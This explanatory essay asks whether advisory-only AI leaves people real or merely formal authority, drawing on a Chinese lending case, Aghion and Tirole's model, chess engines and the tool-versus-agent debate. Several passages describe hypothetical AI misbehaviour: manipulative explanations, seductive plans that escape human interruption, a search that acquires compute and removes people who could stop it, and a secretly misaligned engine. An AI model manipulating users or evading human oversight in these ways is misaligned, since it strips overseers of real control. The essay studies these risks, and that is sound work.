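# Does advisory-only AI leave humans with real authority or only formal authority?

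## Who decides when an AI only advises

Advisory-only AI, or tool AI, gives information or recommendations and leaves every action to people. For example, a program might score a loan application for a bank employee to approve or refuse. Agent AI carries out actions itself. The same program becomes an agent if the bank lets it approve the loan and send the money. Some researchers have proposed keeping very capable AI in the advisory role, reasoning that people stay in charge as long as a person makes every decision. Whether people do stay in charge depends on how that person gets from the AI's recommendation to a decision.

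From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model at a small-business lender in Zhejiang Province, China, decided every loan application with no human involvement. Since then, loan officers have made the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to produce a report that recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer receives the report, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, and then files a decision.

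Suppose the AI's report recommends approval, and the officer signs after a half-hour meeting with the applicant. Under the company's rules, the officer made the decision. But her signature doesn't show whether she spent the meeting testing the report against what the applicant told her or accepted the recommendation because she was tired.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision or overrule someone else's. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. The loan officer certainly has formal authority. Below, "adviser" means the human or AI that makes a recommendation, and "decider" means the person who has the right to decide.

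The distinction between formal and real authority is older than those terms. Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy, distinguished the right to give an order from the chance that anyone obeys it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) summarises his definitions of *Macht*, or power, as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance, and of *Herrschaft*, or imperative control, as the probability that people will obey a command. A formal right to command guarantees neither. Weber also observed that officials who own none of the means of administration may still have substantial control over the bureaucracy.

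In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. Simon had workers and bosses in mind, but the definition also applies to a loan officer who signs whatever an AI model recommends. She has accepted the model's authority, even though the company's rules put her above it. Simon later added that a worker accepts authority only within an "area of acceptance", a limited set of actions. A loan officer might likewise follow the model on ordinary loans but balk at a very large one.

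The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole supplied the terms "formal authority" and "real authority" in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The paper starts from everyday cases: shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. A superior can always overrule her subordinate. But even if she is diligent and he is honest, she will refrain when he is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart, because her own choice would probably be worse.

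Ratification is the decider's approval of a recommendation, and an override is a decision that departs from it. A decider rubber-stamps when she ratifies a recommendation without any information of her own that could have changed her decision. How much she loses by rubber-stamping depends on congruence, written α, which measures how well the adviser's preferred option serves her on a scale from 0 to 1. She loses nothing if α is 1, but if α is 0.6, the adviser's preferred option gives her, on average, 60 per cent of what her own best option would have given.

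*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole to AI, argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. For example, HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found that credit checks often work like a traffic light: green means approval, red means rejection, and only yellow cases go to a risk analyst. Whoever set the thresholds decided which applicants the analyst would consider. That was presumably a person, and *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues more generally that AI moves the gap between formal authority and actual control to the people who design and configure the system. This assumes that the system has no interest in authority for its own sake, which is a reasonably safe assumption for a credit score.

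### Agreeing and deferring

Counting how often deciders follow the advice can be a very misleading measure of real authority, because decider and adviser may agree simply by both being right. Suppose an adviser answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a decider who never looks at the advice is just as accurate. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so they will agree 82 per cent of the time even though the advice has no influence. If they work from the same file and tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree even more often.

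A decider defers when she lets the recommendation settle the matter. This can be sensible if she knows little and the adviser is good. It becomes automation bias when she follows a machine's advice even though her own evidence should have led her to reject it. An officer who signs without having any contrary evidence is rubber-stamping, which is a different failing in some cases and acceptable in others.

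People can agree with an algorithm at nearly the same rate yet have quite different degrees of control over the cases that matter, as a field experiment in lending shows. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes the experiment, in which Tian Lu, who studies information systems, varied whether human evaluators could see the factors behind each recommendation. The algorithm was already very accurate, and following it was usually sensible. Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree substantially more often, but their overrides were more selective and more effective because they could spot cases in which the factors contradicted one another. The gains came from correcting a small set of errors, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

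Evidence of overrides also needs careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues examined about 18,500 loans that officers at the Zhejiang lender approved in 2024, and the model had recommended denying 61 per cent of them. Officers also lent more than the model advised (about 162,000 yuan on average against 127,000), at lower interest rates and for longer. These officers hardly seem to be rubber stamps. But the sample includes only approved loans, so it cannot be used to work out how often officers accepted a recommendation to deny. The company had brought officers back because the model was rejecting too many applicants.

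Real authority did not lead the officers to better results on average, either. Their decisions earned about 13,150 yuan per loan, slightly less than the estimated 13,380 yuan the same loans would have earned on the model's terms. Officers did better in 52 per cent of cases, but a few very bad loans pulled the average down. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), on discrimination in automated decisions, cites evidence from elsewhere that most lender overrides were no better than random or systematically favoured groups that already had an advantage.

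### Three questions to ask of any approval

The most direct test of who controls a decision is whether it would have changed had the advice been different. Everyday records rarely show this, because they contain only the advice the decider received. Experiments can test it by giving similar deciders different advice, or by recording a judgment before and after the advice arrives. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice to judges, mentions a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases when they saw an algorithm's recommendation. On that evidence, the algorithm had modest control over those participants. A high figure would be harder to interpret, because a careful decider ought to respond to good advice. Even an officer who studies the report and finds nothing against it before signing might have refused had it recommended refusal.

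A decider who holds information that the adviser lacks has something to test the advice against. Officers at the Zhejiang lender wrote down what they learned in their meetings, such as that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest or that a construction firm collected its receivables on time. Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit when their comments contained more of this "soft" information, though the effects were modest. They added less when the case was complex or when they were likely to be tired, for example in the half hour before dinner. So the decider must also be in a state to use the information she has. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar standard for scientific work, under which human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, can ask for further checks, and has real power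 to override or escalate. Otherwise approval risks becoming ceremonial, and the person may take the blame for outcomes beyond her control.

Collecting information also takes effort, and people who expect to be bypassed have little reason to do it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) concludes from this that an organisation that wants its people to keep learning about their cases may prefer to give them the decision and to invest less in making the AI reliable.

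*How hard is it for the decider to refuse?* Refusing a recommendation may take time, require a written justification or expose the decider to blame if the adviser proves right. When refusing is hard enough, even a decider with good contrary evidence will sign. At the Zhejiang lender, the pressure ran the other way. The company judged officers partly by how many loans they approved, so accepting a recommended denial could set an officer back from her target. Officers who lagged behind their colleagues, or who decided at the end of a Friday, added less profit than others. After the company began to count defaults explicitly in its evaluations in July 2024, the Friday effect and the effects of personal connections weakened, but the pressure from colleagues' numbers did not. An override made to meet a quota is hardly better evidence of an officer's judgment than automatic acceptance of the recommendation.

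A person's authority is most clearly merely formal when they would have followed the advice whatever it was, know nothing the adviser does not, and would face serious consequences for refusing. No one of these conditions is enough by itself.

### The dispute of November 2026

Until recently, the question mostly concerned narrow systems such as credit models. In late 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies began arguing about it publicly, and their dispute covered decisions of every kind.

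In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, rejected what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball argues that they have overestimated how fast AI displaces people, but he conceded that he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors. He published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

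A week later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, linked the idea to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, who said some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The serious argument for this is that once an AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, more people will die if humans keep making those decisions. Proponents compare this to insisting on human drivers when self-driving cars are safer. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical,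 safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies took the opposite position, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

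Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that competitors repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him against the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

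Observers disagree about how much Amodei's denial settles. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Axios framing was uncharitable at best and the denial was consistent with what Amodei had long said in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, adds that people already give AI some decision-making power whenever they set a coding agent to work. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

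Amodei, Altman and Wang have all said they want people to keep governing. They intend people to keep formal authority, but that leaves open whether people would keep real authority. A minister who signs AI-written recommendations she cannot assess has not handed over government in any constitutional sense, and the AI in her ministry is still "just a tool". Altman came closer to this problem in September, when he told the United Nations Security Council that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Even then, they could still have all their formal powers to vote and sign documents.

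## Karnofsky's tool AI and later proposals for AI that does not act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known argument for keeping AI "just a tool" in 2012. He was explaining his doubts about the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worked on making superintelligent AI safe. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed any very powerful AI would be an agent. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this complaint in full.

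In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both use a data set D to calculate which action A would do most to raise some quantity P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows A to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected that they could do the same with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. He thought a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

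Karnofsky did not expect a tool to deceive its users because it would gain nothing by doing so, just as Google Maps gains nothing when a driver takes its route. The program uses P only to rank the options, and neither step instructs it to increase P in the world. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he considered deliberate deception a problem for a different design, the "oracle", which he understood as an AI with its own goals that people confine and question.

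Critics objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend what else to collect. Once experience showed that some steps worked as intended, people could let the tool take them without review. This is sensible, but a long run of approvals is weak evidence that a step works, because a reviewer who approves everything would produce the same run.

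### What the tool puts on the screen

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that displaying the result is much harder than it sounds. Google Maps only has to draw a line on a map, but the full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a search tree with billions of branches. A far more capable system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted, and would then have to take the answer on faith even if the system was perfectly honest.

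A designer might respond by requiring explanations that users understand, but Yudkowsky thought this would cause new problems. He borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system tells him that he will certainly die soon. He ends his life in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

This criticism of Karnofsky's proposal only partly works, because it assumes a system that chooses its words based on what will happen after someone reads them, whereas Karnofsky's tool finishes its calculation and then reports the result. But companies have good commercial reasons to build the kind of system Yudkowsky feared. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the example of YouTube, whose engineers moved from recommending videos by predicting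 what a person would watch next to a method that accounts for the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said "we can really lead the users toward a different state". Viewers could still click on whatever they liked. Gwern also notes that the people who rate chatbot answers during training easily fall for fluent but wrong text, so the training may reward persuasive mistakes.

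Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, was more concerned with what a summary leaves out. He pointed out in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a plan for a large goal, such as curing all diseases, will be a long series of steps like funding a particular laboratory or emailing a particular politician, and no reader could work out their combined effect. So the reader has to choose between summaries, and she can't tell which are accurate without knowing what each plan does. Armstrong thought spot checks would help a little.

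Armstrong also had a more speculative worry. If a tool scores plans by whether they will reach the goal, it will favour plans that people will not want to stop until it is too late, whether because the plans are good or because they are seductive. Keeping people in the process still has a real advantage under this scoring, because a plan they would abandon halfway scores badly. His example is a plan that starts by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop after the first deaths, so a tool would never propose it, while an agent might carry it out.

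Commenters objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque system, whereas the engineers who maintain a spam filter know how it works and what to adjust. Others replied that most methods better than a basic spam filter were already opaque, and theirs was the stronger argument. By 2016, Karnofsky agreed. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers.

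Armstrong's point about summaries holds even without seduction, and it applies to human advisers as well as AI. An honest official who condenses a file to one page decides what the minister will consider, and whoever drafts a proposal has power over the people who vote on it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Gwern summarises, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. He thought a powerful tool could be dangerous too. Its search for a solution might hit on a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who could interrupt, and the software might carry out that plan. This could happen only if the search were able to affect something outside itself. Karnofsky's design rules that out on paper, but engineers might not keep to it.

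Bostrom also observed that much depends on who chooses the questions, what order they are asked in, and how the answers reach other people. This applies to ordinary credit models as much as to superintelligence.

The most useful idea in his discussion for real authority is that some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a tool gives two factors of a 300-digit number, the user can check them by multiplying, without having to trust the tool, however much cleverer it is than she is. When checking every answer takes too much work, she can at least check a random sample. Advice on loans is harder to check by either method, because a bank that turns an applicant down never learns whether he would have repaid.

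### Will agents replace tools?

Gwern's essay gives two reasons to expect that agents will replace tools. The economic one is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast (Amdahl's law). So if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, she accounts for more of the delay that remains, and her employer has more to gain by removing her. Customers also tend to want the result itself, such as being driven somewhere, rather than advice such as driving directions.

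This argument is strong for high-frequency trading but much weaker for small-business lending, where half an hour with an applicant costs little compared with a bad debt. The Zhejiang lender even brought its loan officers back. Gwern allows for such cases and lists regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters among the things that may slow the change.

The other reason is that agents should become more capable than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can choose to just give answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Acting also helps a system learn. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, tried positions that no human game had contained, and improved from professional to superhuman strength.

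But AlphaGo did that learning in training, and a system that learned by acting can still be limited to advice when people use it. In the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, placed AlphaGo's stones where the screen indicated, and everyone still regarded AlphaGo as Lee's opponent. The capability argument is stronger in programming or laboratory research, where a system has to try something and see what happens before it can give a good answer.

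Yudkowsky had doubted from the start that tools were the natural default. He pointed out that a computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate its memory, and a car doesn't wait for the driver to approve stability control. Most software doesn't talk to people, but the software that does is what they notice. Karnofsky came to share some of this doubt. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls that in 2012 he suspected the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts were worried. By 2016 he thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools.

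For a while, chatbots seemed to support Karnofsky's original prediction, because they were very general and did little except answer questions. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one participant gave Karnofsky credit for this but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because developers were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. The developers have largely succeeded. By late 2026, the leading companies' models write and run software with little supervision, and "tool" no longer describes the most capable systems as people use them. Karnofsky has joined Anthropic, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, and Anthropic sells such agents. Tools remain common in lending, courts and hospitals, where a person usually has to sign the decision.

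When people still use tools and sign off on the results, their real authority depends on whether they check the tools' advice. This is a separate question from whether agents will replace tools, which depends on what companies build and customers buy. Gwern's argument about checking is also separate, and much briefer. He writes that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check it, and that in time they lose the ability to check, like drivers who can no longer find their way without satellite navigation.

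He also disputes that Google Maps is as passive as Karnofsky described. Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users to increase usage, and when many drivers follow the same directions, they change the traffic. Each driver is free to ignore the route, but residents of a side street filled with diverted cars could fairly say that the app sent the cars there.

### Chess with engines

Some chess tournaments let players consult chess programs, called engines, so there is a long record of what people contribute when they have excellent advice and make the final decision on every move. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each with a computer beside him, and drew 3–3. In those years, according to Gwern, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to engines and contributed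 by choosing among the engines' suggestions, and being a grandmaster was no longer essential. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won a large online tournament that included grandmasters.

By about 2007, the human was becoming a liability in human–engine chess teams. Human errors, sometimes just a click on the wrong square, decided more and more games because the opposing engine could exploit them. In 2017, an engine won a major tournament for such teams, and the best team that included a human came third.

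The clearest present-day evidence comes from correspondence chess. Players may use computers freely and, as The Spectator Australia explains, think about a move for days or even weeks. World championship finals have become steadily harder to win, according to figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess organisation:

| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 25.9% |
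| 10th | 1978–84 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 87.5% |

The lower figure for the 32nd final is mostly due to one player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. At least 116 of the 120 games he did not play in, or about 97 per cent, were draws. The 34th final began in December 2024 and is still going on. Tani wrote in August, in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), that 54 per cent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" The remaining games may include some wins, because players have more reason to continue when one of them has a chance of winning.

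Draws are now so common that organisers have trouble finding a winner. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the draw rate at around 98 per cent in many tournaments and announced a trial of a new tiebreak that gives the larger share of the points to the player who ends a drawn game with more material.

Results between players of very different strength are better evidence that players are copying their engines than a high draw rate alone, since two perfect players would presumably draw as well. In one seven-player group that finished in 2025, results published by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) show that six players, rated from 1938 to 2410, drew every game they played with one another. Under the usual rating formula, the highest-rated of the six should score about 94 per cent against the lowest-rated. One small group can't establish much, but it fits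 the idea that differences between the people no longer affect the results.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes what a strong player can still add. A few years earlier, he could beat opponents by finding moves that the engines had missed. In one game, the engines of the time preferred a line that left White a pawn ahead in an endgame that was a draw, because Black could set up a blockade. Edwards instead chose a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won.

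In the world final against Sergey Osipov, Edwards had a four-step plan to lure a black pawn up the board that was too long for the engines to calculate. He needed 37 moves to make the pawn advance one square. Forcing it further would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn. Edwards became champion with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error.

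Edwards had real authority over his moves against Osipov, since another player with the same engine would almost certainly have played differently. But that authority made no difference to the result. Correspondence players decide under nearly ideal conditions, with plenty of time and nobody to punish them for overriding the engine. Their contribution has shrunk anyway, because they now have very little knowledge to add to the engine's analysis.

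This loss of control doesn't harm the player. The engine looks for the move with the best chance of a good result, which is also what the player wants, so α is close to 1 and following the engine doesn't worsen her results. It is therefore sensible for her to rubber-stamp every move. If the maker had secretly designed the engine to prolong games, say because it charged by the hour, she would find its moves just as hard to fault but would sometimes lose by following them. Chess shows how far an adviser's superior knowledge can reduce the decider's role, but not whether advisers in other fields will deserve the same trust.

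### Designs that try to avoid manipulation

Later proposals for AI that doesn't act took the problem of influence more seriously than Karnofsky did. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each limited to a task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of the services would develop new ones, and no single agent would be in charge. Gwern reads the report as making the economic claim that narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency, which is the opposite of his own claim.

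Drexler has a good answer to Armstrong's worry about seductive plans, which is to select advice by the results it would have *if accepted*. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 if people adopted it but has only a 30 per cent chance of adoption, while plan B would be worth 6 and has a 90 per cent chance. A system that selects advice by its expected results will recommend B, because 0.9 × 6 is 5.4 and 0.3 × 10 is only 3. It will also choose wording that makes acceptance more likely. Under Drexler's rule, the system recommends A and gains nothing by making it sound more appealing. He recognised that competition could undo this, because customers may prefer advisers whose advice appeals to them.

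This removes a motive for manipulation, but it doesn't help the user judge whether plan A is really worth 10. If she can't judge that, she has a better adviser but still only formal authority.

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. The system would learn only to explain what it observes, whereas ordinary chatbots learn to imitate people and then to please them. Ideally, it would answer a question with the probability that the evidence supports, and because there is only one such number, it could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June that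 year to develop the idea.

An AI that gives probabilities leaves more for a person to decide than one that gives recommendations. If the system estimates a 5 per cent chance that a drug will damage the liver, someone still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk, and may know more about that than the system does. But that person depends entirely on the system for the estimate, and on whoever thought to ask about liver damage.

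Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was above a set threshold. In this role, the system is no longer an adviser in the ordinary sense, because no person makes the individual decisions. The control people keep is mostly the ability to set the threshold.

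### Keeping the office and losing the influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any AI deceiving them or seizing power. Companies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of that work, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, though elections could still take place and ministers could keep their offices. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers' goodwill, and one funded by the output of machines might behave similarly.

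An advice-only rule would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition. A minister may be entitled to spend a month examining an AI's recommendation, but if rival governments act on theirs the same afternoon, waiting a month puts her at a serious disadvantage, and she will probably settle for an hour. In Gwern's economic argument, competition removes the person from the process, whereas here she remains but no longer has time to check the recommendation.

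Critics have replied that people with trustworthy AI advisers would foresee this loss of influence. They could ask their advisers whether it was happening and how to reverse it, and they would still have their votes, shares and legal powers to act on the answer. This is a reasonable objection, and *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on reasoning about incentives rather than measurements of influence already lost. But the critics' remedy works only if the advice is good and people can act on it together. A minister who can't assess her AI's recommendations on tax or defence is no better able to assess what it tells her about her remaining influence.

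## Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior who can overrule but does not

A minister who can't assess her AI's recommendations may still be right to sign them. Aghion and Tirole worked out when a superior should sign what a subordinate proposes, when she should investigate for herself, and how much control each choice leaves her. They had companies and governments in mind, but most of the model also fits an AI adviser. The main exception is their explanation of why a superior can gain by giving up some control.

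### Why an uninformed superior approves

A superior and her subordinate have to choose one project from a list or choose none. They could be a board and its managers, or a thesis supervisor and a student. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. The best one for the superior would bring her a profit of B. The subordinate has a different favourite, perhaps because it would help his career or take less work. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets αB on average, where α is his congruence with her. Choosing none yields zero. At least one project on the list is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than picking none.

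Each of them then investigates. With probability E, the superior learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns this with probability e, and otherwise also learns nothing. Working harder raises these probabilities. The superior's disutility from this work is g(E), which rises more steeply as E approaches 1. The subordinate then makes a recommendation and the superior decides.

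If her investigation succeeds, she picks her own favourite and gets B, whatever he recommended. If only his succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. If both fail, he admits that he doesn't know and nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The middle term comes from the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. In those cases the superior knows nothing about the projects. If she refuses the subordinate's proposal, she gives up αB and gets zero, and if she imposes a different project, she might hit on the disastrous one. As long as α is above zero, her best option is to rubber-stamp the proposal, even if the subordinate can't prove anything about his project and merely asks her to trust him.

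She does have a choice earlier on, about how hard to investigate. If she learns the answer she gets B, and if she doesn't she can still expect αeB from her subordinate. Success is therefore worth (1 − αe)B to her, and she should keep investigating until a little more effort would cost more than it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here g′(E) is the extra cost of raising E slightly. The left side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or more congruent, so the superior investigates less. Aghion and Tirole also considered a superior who starts investigating only after the proposal arrives, like a loan officer who already has the model's report, and got essentially the same results.

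### An AI adviser in numbers

Let B be 1 and the cost of investigating be E²/2, so that g′(E) = E and the superior's best choice is E = 1 − αe. Suppose the adviser is an AI whose e depends only on its design. It controls the decisions where it has found the answer and the superior hasn't, a share (1 − E)e of the total.

If α is 0.9 and the AI knows the answer half the time, the superior sets E at 0.55 and the AI controls 23 per cent of decisions. If her department then buys a system that knows the answer 99 per cent of the time, she cuts E to 0.11 and the AI controls 88 per cent. She still has the right to overrule it, and her payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

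The table adds three cases in which the AI is just as well informed but serves the superior less well. In the simplest version of the model, α is also the probability that both parties favour the same project, so she overrides a share E(1 − α) of the recommendations she receives.

| Case | True α | e | E | Decisions the AI controls | Recommendations overridden | Superior's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
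| AI knows the answer half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 23% | 5.5% | 0.60 |
| AI nearly always knows | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 88% | 1.1% | 0.90 |
| Less congruent AI | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 49% | 25% | 0.62 |
| Less congruent AI, but she believes α is 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 88% | 5.5% | 0.54 |
| Less congruent AI, and checking costs five times as much | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 89% | 5.1% | 0.52 |

A superior who wrongly believes that α is 0.9 expects a payoff of 0.90 but gets 0.54. If she had known the real α, she would have investigated far more and got 0.62. She still does slightly better than the 0.50 she would get with no adviser, but she would do worse than that if the real α were below about 0.45.

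In three of the five cases she overrides about 5 per cent of recommendations. In one, the AI controls less than a quarter of decisions, and in the other two it controls nearly nine-tenths. An auditor who saw only the override rate couldn't tell these cases apart.

Aghion and Tirole recognised that real authority is hard to measure. They suggested counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warned that subordinates don't propose what they expect a superior to reject. They also suggested looking at who benefits from decisions and whom people in the organisation court. By that last test, a job applicant who rewrites her CV to suit the screening software is treating it as having more real authority than the manager who signs the offer.

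### What moves control towards the subordinate

Anything that makes investigating harder or less rewarding for the superior gives the subordinate more control. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, so she learns less about their projects and endorses more bad ones. The last row of the table roughly illustrates this overload, and the insurance reviewers and military officers who approve cases within seconds are an extreme example.

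Aghion and Tirole found that a company should always give a superior more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. An overloaded boss can't interfere much, which gives her subordinates more reason to look for good projects. She would do even better to supervise fewer people and spend the time she saved playing golf, but her subordinates wouldn't believe that she would do that instead of interfering.

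Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose investigating does nothing worse than delay the project, which will earn money for a limited number of days. Ignoring interest, the superior should approve without investigating if α/(1 − α) is at least as large as her initial daily chance of finding the answer multiplied by the project's life in days. With a 10 per cent chance per day and an α of 0.9, she should do so for any project that will last 90 days or less. With an α of 0.5, the limit is ten days. A subordinate whose project she wouldn't like may therefore want to submit it late, although that might make her suspicious. Company directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to accept it.

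Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because each can leave the work to the others. If two partners who share the profit equally replace the superior in the first row of the table, each investigates less than she did, and the probability that at least one of them finds the answer falls from 0.55 to 0.38. But if investigating gets much harder the more one person does, two people doing a little each can learn more than one person doing a lot. Superiors with conflicting aims may each have more reason to investigate, but a clever subordinate can play them off against each other.

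Better measurement of results also gives subordinates more control. If a company can reward a subordinate for profits, he looks harder for good projects and his superior has less reason to check them. In the 1980s, General Electric's head office ran its established businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. An AI with a long record of accurate forecasts would similarly give its users good reason to check its advice less.

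Finally, a superior may build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. She knows of a better project but lets the subordinate's choice stand, so that he and his colleagues will keep trying. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping.

### Refusing to approve without evidence

In the basic model, an uninformed superior has no useful threat because she prefers the subordinate's favourite project to no project. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole give her one by changing the example to include three projects worth considering, one of which would lose her money. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. Once he does, she approves whichever of the other two he recommends.

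A loan officer could do the same by refusing to sign until she has seen bank statements showing that the applicant isn't already in default. She still wouldn't know whether the loan was the best use of the bank's money, so the AI model would keep real authority over that. But she would have real authority to prevent one kind of disaster, a loan to someone already in default. This works only if she can verify the evidence herself rather than rely on an AI's assurance that there is no default.

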